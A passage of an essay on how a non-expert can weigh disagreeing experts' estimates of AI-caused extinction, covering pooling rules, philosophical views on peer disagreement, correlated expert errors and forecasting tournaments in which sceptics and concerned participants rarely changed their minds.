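Hill's approach explains why someone might use 5% in conversation but refuse to stake much on it. But few decisions have higher stakes than those about extinction, so people who follow it would have to use the widest range where they most need guidance. The grades in this table are also only a stand-in. They rest on the assumption that answers near the middle are the most reliable, which nothing in the ten numbers shows.

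It may be better to apply the range to the experts' weights instead of their answers. Equal weights imply that each of the ten experts has exactly a 10% chance of being the one to follow, and there may be little or no evidence for that. If the person deferring to them says only that each expert deserves between half and double an equal share, each weight can be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The weighted average of their answers then runs from about 8%, with the most weight on the lowest answers, to about 30%, with the most on the highest. Every expert still counts, and no single expert sets either end of the range. The experts who answered zero also don't keep the low end stuck at zero when new evidence arrives, because every permitted weighting includes some experts who gave higher answers. After evidence that is five times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't, the range moves to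 between 31% and 68%.

The range of weights shows which decisions depend on the assumption of equal trust in the experts. A single mixture with low resilience doesn't show this, though it does show that the 16.3% could change a great deal if the person learned which experts to trust. A precaution that costs 50 units is worth buying on every permitted weighting, and one that costs 400 is worth buying on none. At 150 units, buying is better on equal weights, but refusing is better on some of the other permitted weightings. Savage would tell the person to average over the weights as well and act on the result. They can do that when they have to choose and still know that the decision at 150 units depends on how they divided their trust.

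## What principles of disagreement ask of someone who is not a peer

Someone who divides their trust equally among ten experts is borrowing a rule that philosophers devised for people who disagree with an *epistemic peer*, someone as well informed and as likely to judge a question correctly as they are. Matheson notes in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that much of the work on disagreement is about what to believe when a peer disagrees with you. AI researchers may well be one another's peers, but the modest reasoner knows far less than they do and so is not a peer of any of them.

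### How to respond to a peer

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga defends the *equal weight view*, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend, whom you have always considered as good a judge as you are, watch a close horse race. You think horse A won, and your friend is just as sure that horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right this time, you could be 70% confident the next time too. After many such disagreements, you would be almost sure that you were the better judge, without learning the result of any race. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that you should be 50% confident that you are right.

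Elga's general rule is that when someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking about the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. The rule applies whether you consider the other person a better or worse judge than yourself, and it also covers absurd answers. In *Epistemology of disagreement* (2007), Christensen, who is sympathetic to splitting the difference, discusses friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill. In Elga's version, you get $28 and your friend gets $280. Before doing the sum, you would have expected any answer that struck you as insane to be wrong, so you can keep to $28.

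*Steadfast* views allow you to keep your opinion, or most of it, when a peer disagrees. Some philosophers think you may favour your own judgment simply because it is yours. Others think you may keep it only if you have read the evidence correctly, in which case your peer ought to adopt your view. Kelly adds in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) that several credences may be reasonable on the same evidence. If one person has a credence of 0.7 and another's is slightly lower, and both know that both credences are reasonable, neither has an obvious reason to change.

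Kelly's main proposal is the *total evidence view*, on which you should take account of both the original evidence and what other people make of it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, which is the credence you have, while a peer who has seen the same evidence has 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5, whatever the evidence was. Kelly thinks the evidence still matters after you have both reacted to it, but he also denies that someone who has read it correctly can ignore everybody else. A mathematician who has found a sound proof should become less sure of it if one colleague after another examines it and says it is faulty. The more peers who have judged independently, the more their opinions count relative to the original evidence.

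### The view from outside the dispute

These philosophers disagree about what each researcher should do, but much less about what an onlooker should do. Kelly imagines a third party who, like Oliver in Lewis's example of the oak, knows only that two equally well-informed people disagree, one with a credence of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Kelly too thinks the midpoint, 0.5, is at least as reasonable for the third party as any other credence. He objected to peers splitting the difference because it ignores evidence they can examine, but the onlooker doesn't have that evidence. Someone who thinks the peer with the correct reading should stand firm can agree, because an onlooker who can't tell which peer that is should mix the two credences, as in the linear pool.

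However, Kelly's example is too symmetrical to settle which average to use, because the mean, the median and the log-odds pool of 0.2 and 0.8 are all 0.5. The three differ widely for the ten-answer panel, and the dispute between Elga and Kelly does not help the modest reasoner choose among them.

Elga's reply to his critics also helps researchers more than onlookers. The critics object that the equal weight view would make us suspend judgment on almost everything controversial. Elga answers that people who disagree about a controversial issue usually disagree about many related ones too. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether human beings have souls and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion and needn't give Beth's view equal weight. Similarly, an AI researcher who expects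 slow progress and easily corrected systems will doubt the judgment of a colleague who expects neither. A modest reasoner has no opinions on these related questions, and so has no such reason to discount either researcher.

### Conciliating on the experts' behalf

*Conciliation* means moving one's credence toward that of the people who disagree. If the panel's experts are peers, equal weight is right, and none of them has yet taken the others into account, each ought to move to 16.3%. A modest reasoner who averages their answers gets the same figure. The mean stays the same even if all ten have already moved part of the way. If each has moved halfway, their answers run from about 8% to 48% and the standard deviation halves. The results of the other rules do change. The median rises from 5% to 10.7%, and the log-odds pool, with the zeros set at 0.1%, rises from 4.4% to 14%.

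The mean changes if only some of the experts conciliate. If the five least worried move to 16.3% and the others stay put, the mean of the ten answers becomes 24%. If the five most worried move instead, it becomes 9%. The same ten experts, with the same evidence and original opinions, could therefore give an onlooker either figure, depending on which of them conciliated. To avoid this, the onlooker needs what Lewis calls credences by the experts' own lights, so that each judgment is counted once.

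The modest reasoner can't assume that every answer already reflects the others, at least if experts conciliate by averaging probabilities. An expert who gives any weight to a colleague's 80% can't end up at exactly 0. Even if the 0 is really 0.5% rounded down, that expert gave a weight of less than 3% to the other nine's average of about 18%. The expert at 80% gave the others' average of 9% a weight of at most 22%, and that much only if they started at 100%. We can't tell whether the answers in the middle were revised, since 10% could be an expert's own reading or an original 2% revised upward.

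At least one in twenty respondents to the 2023 survey answered 0, and researchers who have argued about the risk at length have mostly not moved closer to agreement. So we shouldn't assume that the respondents had already taken one another's opinions into account.

Elga describes a better way to use an adviser who lacks something you know. Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, a modest reasoner who has read the survey results knows how all the other researchers answered, which no respondent knew when answering. The most useful figure from each researcher would therefore be the one they'd give after studying the results, which the survey didn't collect.

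### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Some of these difficulties would go away if the modest reasoner could tell which experts to trust. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when experts disagree: the arguments they exchange, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, signs of bias, and track records.

A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. He counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, though he warns that quick and polished replies may only reflect practice at debating. The test is probably weaker than usual in the debate about extinction, because much of the argument concerns systems nobody has built, and either side can answer an objection with another conjecture.

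Credentials give a non-expert little help in choosing which researchers to defer to. Hinton and LeCun are both famous for their work on neural networks, and they disagree about the danger. The most cited respondents to the 2023 survey were about as likely as the rest to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. These researchers' credentials are also in AI research, not in forecasting.

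Goldman illustrates bias with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. AI researchers have interests that could bias them either way. People at an AI company may want to believe that its products are safe, or that they are powerful enough to be dangerous, while many who work on safety rely on funders who take the danger seriously. University and industry researchers had the same median, 5%, on the survey's extinction questions, so there is no sign of a similar gap between them, but this comparison would not reveal a bias that both groups share.

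Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but when the day comes, anyone in the city can look up and check. Novices can't check extinction forecasts this way. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to check, and if it doesn't, we learn little about who was right. Suppose one expert gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If we survive the ten years, the second expert's credibility relative to the first should rise by a factor of only 1.1.

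In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if outsiders have no test of expertise in it and no connected field provides one. The study of extinction from AI may not be quite so isolated. Outsiders can see whether researchers' systems work, and can check their forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year. But they can't see whether people who do well at these things are also better at judging the risk of extinction.

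### When agreement adds nothing

That leaves the number of experts on each side. If a novice learns that an expert, X, believes some claim, Goldman's analysis tells them to multiply their odds on the claim by

P(X believes it, if it is true) / P(X believes it, if it is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply the odds again, this time by the probability that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree with X if it were false. If Y is a disciple who always repeats X, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true if Y repeats X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement raises the odds only if Y would have been more likely to disagree had X been wrong, for example because Y ran a separate experiment or checked X's reasons.

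In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is true in general. One exception seems to be when followers have chosen their leader well. If a hundred capable students know a teacher's work and adopt the teacher's views, their choice is some evidence that the teacher is reliable, even if none of them has examined the question. But the hundredth student adds much less evidence than a hundredth independent judge would.

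### Why nobody can defer fully to two experts

If these criteria don't single out one expert, the modest reasoner will have to defer to several. Deferring *fully* to an expert on a question means adopting whatever probability the expert gives. Suppose two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, are both reliable, and you plan to adopt Al's probability of rain if you hear only Al, Bert's if you hear only Bert, and the average of the two if you hear both. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (2018), proved that nobody with consistent probabilities can do all three unless they are certain beforehand that Al and Bert will agree.

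To see why, suppose 80% is the highest probability that either of them might give, and Al gives it. If you defer to him fully, your credence is 80%. You also know that if you then heard Bert, you would average the two forecasts. Bert's can't be above 80%, so the average would be 80% or lower. Your credence now has to equal the average of the credences you might have after hearing Bert, weighted by how likely each is. So it can be 80% only if you are sure that Bert will also give 80%. The same reasoning then applies to the next highest figure they might give, and so on down.

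Switching to another average doesn't avoid the problem. *How to serve two epistemic masters* (Wroński and Gyenis, 2024) shows that it arises for every rule that puts the result strictly between two differing answers, including the log-odds pool, as long as the experts have finitely many possible answers. The paper also shows that, under any of these rules, you can't fully trust an expert whose possible answers go higher or lower than the other's.

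A person who hears only Yampolskiy's 99.99% shouldn't adopt it, even if they trust him as much as any other expert, because they know that other experts would give far lower figures. In Gallow's example, two experts, Al and Bert, might each say 1/3 or 2/3. Gallow suggests deferring to neither separately, so someone who hears only that Al said 1/3 has a credence of 5/12, to allow for the chance that Bert said 2/3. Elga also thinks full deference is rarely sensible, since he would conclude that his weather forecaster was crazy if she announced that it was going to rain eggplants.

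A weaker kind of deference allows more disagreement. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about experts who are unsure whether their own opinions deserve deference, as researchers with higher-order uncertainty may be. You can't copy everything such an expert believes, because if you assume that this is the expert to follow, you are certain of something the expert doubts. Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions rather than your own, which doesn't require you to match their credences exactly.

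Suppose Al and Bert each forecast the chance of rain, and four cases are equally likely: both say 10%, both say 90%, Al says 40% and Bert says 60%, or Al says 60% and Bert says 40%. You average their forecasts. If you hear only that Al said 40%, your credence in rain is 50%, so you don't fully defer to Al. But before hearing any forecast, you would rather let Al decide whether you should carry an umbrella than decide for yourself. The same is true of Bert, and of any other decision that depends only on rain.

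This works because Al and Bert disagree only about middling probabilities. AI researchers, though, disagree most about the extremes. Suppose a precaution costs 750 units and would prevent a loss of 1,000. The panel member who answered 80% would buy it, but a modest reasoner who averages the ten answers would not. The reasoner therefore wouldn't want that expert to decide, but might be glad to let the same expert decide on cheaper precautions.

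### Treating each answer as evidence

Averaging is not the only way to learn from opinions. Kelly compares other people's beliefs to litmus paper. Red paper is evidence of acid because the paper reliably turns red in acid, and a good forecaster's belief is evidence of rain for the same kind of reason. Goldman's ratios apply this idea to yes-or-no beliefs. In 2016 Kenny Easwaran and three colleagues proposed a rule for probabilities, called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". As Wroński and Gyenis state it, answers of a and b from two experts combine to

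ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

Two answers of 10% therefore combine to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2%, whereas any average would give 10%. Gallow's proof doesn't apply to Upco because the result can be outside the range of the answers. In some of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, a person who uses Upco can fully trust both experts. In others, that person can't fully trust an expert whom someone who averages could trust.

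A result of 1.2% seems strange when both experts said 10%. But Upco, like the multiplication that Dietrich and List recommend, takes the experts' evidence to be independent. It also takes 50% as everyone's starting point, so each answer of 10% cuts the odds by a factor of nine, from 1 to 1/81 in all. For a different starting point, the rule becomes

combined odds = (odds of a × odds of b) / starting odds.

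Two answers of 10% then combine to 10% if both experts started there, and to 55% if both started at 1%.

### How many experts a survey contains

The assumption of independence is at least as doubtful as the starting point. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had studied at Oxford believed in a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen did not believe this was an accident. Kelly also points out that even if two people have not influenced each other, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence if they would react to the same evidence in the same way.

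A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, then the average of n experts is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the *effective number* of experts.

| Correlation between errors | Ten-answer panel | 149 answers (2022) | 1,321 answers (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 149 | 1,321 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.7 |
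| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between answers is 0.2, the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question count as about five independent answers. The 149 answers from the year before would already count as 4.9, so the larger survey would have added almost nothing. The effective number of answers can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, however many researchers reply.

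The margin of error grows as the researchers' errors become more correlated. The 2023 survey's standard error of 0.6 points measures how far its average is likely to be from the right figure only if that correlation is zero. If the correlation is 0.2, the expected error is about 11.5 points, nearly all of it from an error the researchers share. Nobody knows the true correlation, and the survey's standard deviation of 23 points is compatible with any value below 1.

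We can put the effective number into Upco as well. On the log-odds scale, if the experts' evidence follows a bell curve and is equally correlated between every pair,

combined log-odds = starting log-odds + m × (average log-odds − starting log-odds),

where m is the effective number. If the experts are independent, this is Upco. If they all have the same evidence, m is 1 and the result is the log-odds pool. The table applies it to the eight members of the panel who didn't answer 0, since a single zero would again make the result 0.

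| Everyone's starting point | Independent evidence | Correlation of 0.2 | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 24 million | 0.08% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 17% | 12% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 97% | 45% | 10.7% |

So the same eight answers can support near certainty that AI will cause extinction or near certainty that it won't. The surveys don't show what the researchers' starting beliefs were, and the researchers have mostly read the same work. The right-hand column is therefore probably closest to the truth, and multiplying the answers together is much riskier than averaging them.

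### Going back to a starting point

Treating answers as evidence does reveal something that the linear pool misses. The pool's weights assume that one of the experts is worth following. Suppose there is instead some chance, g, that they are all guessing. In that case the modest reasoner has learned nothing from them and should keep the credence they started with. It follows that

deferent credence = (1 − g) × pooled credence + g × starting credence.

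People who are guessing usually give more varied answers than people who are responding to the same facts, so a wide spread should raise g, the probability that the experts are guessing. Suppose the modest reasoner begins with g at 20% and thinks a spread like the panel's is three times as likely if the experts are guessing. After seeing the answers, they should raise g to 43%. If their starting credence in extinction was 1%, their deferent credence is now 9.7% instead of 16.3%. If it was 50%, their deferent credence is 31%. Disagreement moves them toward their starting credence, which can make them more or less alarmed.

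Experts' answers can also vary widely without guessing, though, because the experts have found different pieces of evidence or because they form two camps, one of which is right. A better reason to return to the starting point, from Goldman's analysis, is that the experts would have given much the same answers whether or not extinction was coming. Suppose an expert who answers 20% or more counts as worried, and each expert has a 40% chance of being worried if AI is going to cause extinction and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the experts are independent, each of the panel's three worried answers doubles the odds of extinction, and each of the seven others multiplies them by 0.75. Together, the ten answers multiply the odds by 1.07, so they barely change the modest reasoner's belief.

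Whether this is still modesty depends on where the starting credence comes from. If it comes from the person's own impression of the arguments about AI, they are relying on the opinion they meant to set aside, which may itself be a guess. It is more modest to start from something that requires no view about AI, such as how rarely a new technology has killed a large share of humanity. But the person still has to choose that starting point, and someone else might start from how often a more capable species has displaced a less capable one and get a much higher figure.

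Someone who simply averages the experts' credences adopts the experts' starting points instead of choosing their own. That is reasonable while g is small. Estimating g is compatible with modesty because it is a judgment about the experts, not about AI. But as g grows, a person's credence in extinction depends more on their own starting point, and eventually it is no longer deferent.

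## Experiments in which opponents tried to persuade each other

If experts disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence or misunderstood one another, their views should converge once they explain their reasons to each other. A survey can't test this because its respondents don't talk to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested it twice, and both times the two sides hardly moved.

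### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) confirmed when the first results came in. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, swaps the two numbers in her introduction, but her table has 88 superforecasters answering.)

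Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, then refined them in teams and explained them in writing. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants, so for questions about the years after 2030 the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*. They asked each participant to also predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored them on the accuracy of these predictions. They also gave prizes for good explanations. Participants therefore had a reason to understand their opponents and to argue well, but no direct reason to change their minds.

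Hadshar gives the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000.

| By the year | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100, so part of the dispute must be about timing. A survey after the tournament also suggests this. Participants were told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 6%. For extinction by 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%.

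The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that "few minds were changed" during the tournament, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise conclude that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

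The format may have been partly to blame. One participant, commenting below the announcement, doubted that slow comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another needed about 90 minutes for a single forecast about pandemics and usually waited more than a week for feedback from teammates, most of them anonymous. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group. Worry about AI is common among effective altruists, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

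The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When Hadshar's colleagues asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. Someone who defers to forecasters about priorities may therefore get similar advice from people whose probabilities differ eightfold.

### Eight weeks between two opposed groups

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people sceptical of the danger from AI and eleven concerned about it (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the team found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy,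 which funded the project.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the human population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

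| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of the two medians | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Log-odds pool of the two medians | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. For someone who trusts both groups equally, taking the mean of their final estimates still gives a probability six times as high as pooling their log-odds.

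Given the lack of movement, the participants' disagreement was probably real and not noise in their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly. If the extreme estimates had mostly been errors in turning beliefs into numbers, later estimates should have drifted toward the middle even without persuasion, because people seldom repeat a large error by chance. The participants could remember their first answers, which weakens this test, but eight weeks of scrutiny should have exposed most careless numbers. The study can't show how common such extreme views are, because its 22 participants were chosen for holding them.

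### Discoveries that would change their minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptic and the concerned participant in a typical pair gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow this gap by about 5%, to 21.5 points on average.

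The sceptics thought such a finding only about 1% likely. They would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened, but lower it only to about 0.09% if it didn't. Concerned participants would be reassured if 2030 came without the finding, since AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that no single question is likely to close a large gap, because people who expected the answer to bring them together would already disagree less.

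Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one group. Concerned participants would learn most from research on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about seeing an AI seek power in harmful ways. Neither group would learn much from AI's economic effects over the next few years.

A modest reasoner could learn more from a crux than either group does, because the answer is also evidence about which group to trust. Suppose the concerned group had given METR's finding a 25% chance, a figure invented here, against the sceptics' 1%. A modest reasoner who trusted the groups equally would start with a deferent credence in extinction of 12.6%. If METR made the finding, the concerned group's share of the trust would rise from 50% to 96%, and the deferent credence would rise to about 24% even if nobody in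 either group changed their estimate. If METR didn't make the finding, the deferent credence would fall to about 11%. However, this assumes that people who are right about AI in 2030 are more likely to be right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy in the tournament and views on long-run risk.

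Another highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information, though some may simply follow their peers. In either case, the 22 estimates are not independent of one another.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population and very low human well-being. Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the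 sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

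The groups did agree about the risk over a thousand years, but this agreement is of limited use. Rosenberg and colleagues lengthened the period and added milder outcomes at the same time, so we can't tell which change brought the groups together. Someone who defers to both groups and wants a probability of extinction this century still has to choose between about 0.1% and 20%, or combine them. The evidence is clearer on whether the danger deserves attention, because many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One called the risk low at a glance but "far too high considering the stakes".

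### A short reading and a public talk

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether a short text could change the minds of people who work in AI. The 111 respondents included academics, engineers and safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read a passage chosen at random and rated the statements again.

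Three of the passages were warnings: one by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no statistically significant effect. The warnings produced much the same response as the magazine article.

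The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Before the reading, answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale. A simple comparison of two passages would therefore have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, although comparing people with their own earlier answers makes the test more sensitive. Field also measured agreement with statements, so we don't know whether anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction changed. About 10% of the people he emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

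A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 people, about half the audience, gave before and after the event. Each time, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

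The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | Respondents | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
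| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates had no significant correlation with their familiarity with the topic. Afterwards, the more familiar people gave lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25, so persuasion had opened a gap between them and the newcomers. This makes sense if the more familiar people had already heard the arguments, since people should change their minds mainly in response to arguments that are new to them. By the same reasoning, experts who don't change their estimates after a debate may already have taken its arguments into account.

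The Harvard audience is a poor guide to how researchers would react. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their mean estimate before the talk was already three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, and the decline among self-described experts comes from two people. There was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares repeated the question immediately after the talk, when some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study shows that an hour of argument can raise some newcomers' estimates, but not that the new estimates are better or lasting.

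### Why so few experts moved

Lack of time may explain some of the tournament's result, but it is a weak explanation for the follow-up. Participants in the follow-up put in 25 to 100 hours each, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. One reader of the institute's summary did notice that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Perhaps a thousand hours would have brought the groups together, though nothing in the first eight weeks suggests so. If time is the obstacle, someone who defers to the experts should be ready to revise their credence, because the experts may still change their minds. They shouldn't revise it now unless they have reason to expect the experts to move in a particular direction.

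The disagreement fits better with different starting probabilities. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

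People who start with different probabilities can agree about all the evidence and still not converge, because the evidence multiplies their odds by the same factor. Evidence ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would have moved the sceptics from 0.1% to 1% and the concerned group from 25% to 77%, tripling the gap in percentage points. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities and update correctly can't go on disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. So if these participants were reasoning perfectly, they must have started with different probabilities.

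If different starting points are the main cause of the disagreement, an onlooker can't expect more debate to settle it, and a linear pool of the participants' estimates will depend on how many people with each starting point the organisers happened to recruit.

Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast the future. This difference can't fully explain the gap between their estimates. Suppose the concerned group's argument, if sound, implies a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Someone who thinks that 95% of such arguments fail should still put the risk at 2.5% or more. To reach the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, they would have to give the argument less than a 1 in 400 chance of being sound. The sceptics' expectations about timing probably explain much of the gap, because someone who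 expects humans to remain in charge until 2450 can accept much of the argument and still think 2100 is too early for a catastrophe.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what the failure to persuade shows. One pointed out that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, because precedent counts against them. Another replied that an argument that can't persuade capable people with good forecasting records is very probably not good enough. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the sceptics were to accept a sound argument. Suppose an onlooker gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound, and thinks an unsound one would fail to persuade the sceptics 95% of the time. If a sound one would fail 20% of the time, the onlooker's credence that the argument is sound should drop to 17%. If a sound one would fail 80% of the time, it should drop only to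 46%. The same test applies to the sceptics' arguments, which did not change the concerned group's views very much.

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. They say the tournament's result would be more puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Someone who overestimates how many people share their view will also see less reason to change it.

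This evidence is suggestive, but a person who sincerely thinks the danger lies several decades away would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run. The superforecasters hardly changed their estimates either. They predicted other people's forecasts better overall, but Hadshar notes that this was because they were better at predicting one another, and that both groups predicted the experts about equally well. If both sides were stubborn, their refusal to move is weak evidence about the arguments, and an onlooker should pool their estimates as if the debate had never happened. If only one side was stubborn, its estimates deserve less weight, but these experiments give no firm basis for saying which side that was.

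### What has changed since

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, and the adversarial collaboration began a few weeks after GPT-4's. Both predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, and Field's survey predates most of them. Nobody seems to have repeated either of the institute's experiments.

The closest thing to a repeat comes from the institute's LEAP panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap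 between them. Nobody had set out to persuade them, so the most likely cause is nine months of news about AI. This fits the sceptics' statement in 2023 that demonstrations would do more than theory to change their minds.

The panel's next survey also found the groups close together on smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. But neither question was about extinction, and in 2022 the two groups had often agreed about near-term AI while disagreeing widely about whether it would kill everyone.

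## Whether researchers form two camps

We can't infer from the adversarial collaboration how AI researchers in general divide, because its organisers picked people from the two ends of the range of opinion. If researchers do form two camps, someone who defers to them could settle much of the disagreement at once by learning which camp to trust. No single discovery is likely to do that if researchers' views vary gradually.

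### What two camps would look like

If researchers formed two camps, their estimates of the chance of extinction would cluster around two values, with few in between. A researcher who held one of the beliefs behind a camp's estimates would usually hold the others. And you could roughly predict a researcher's estimate from their camp alone.

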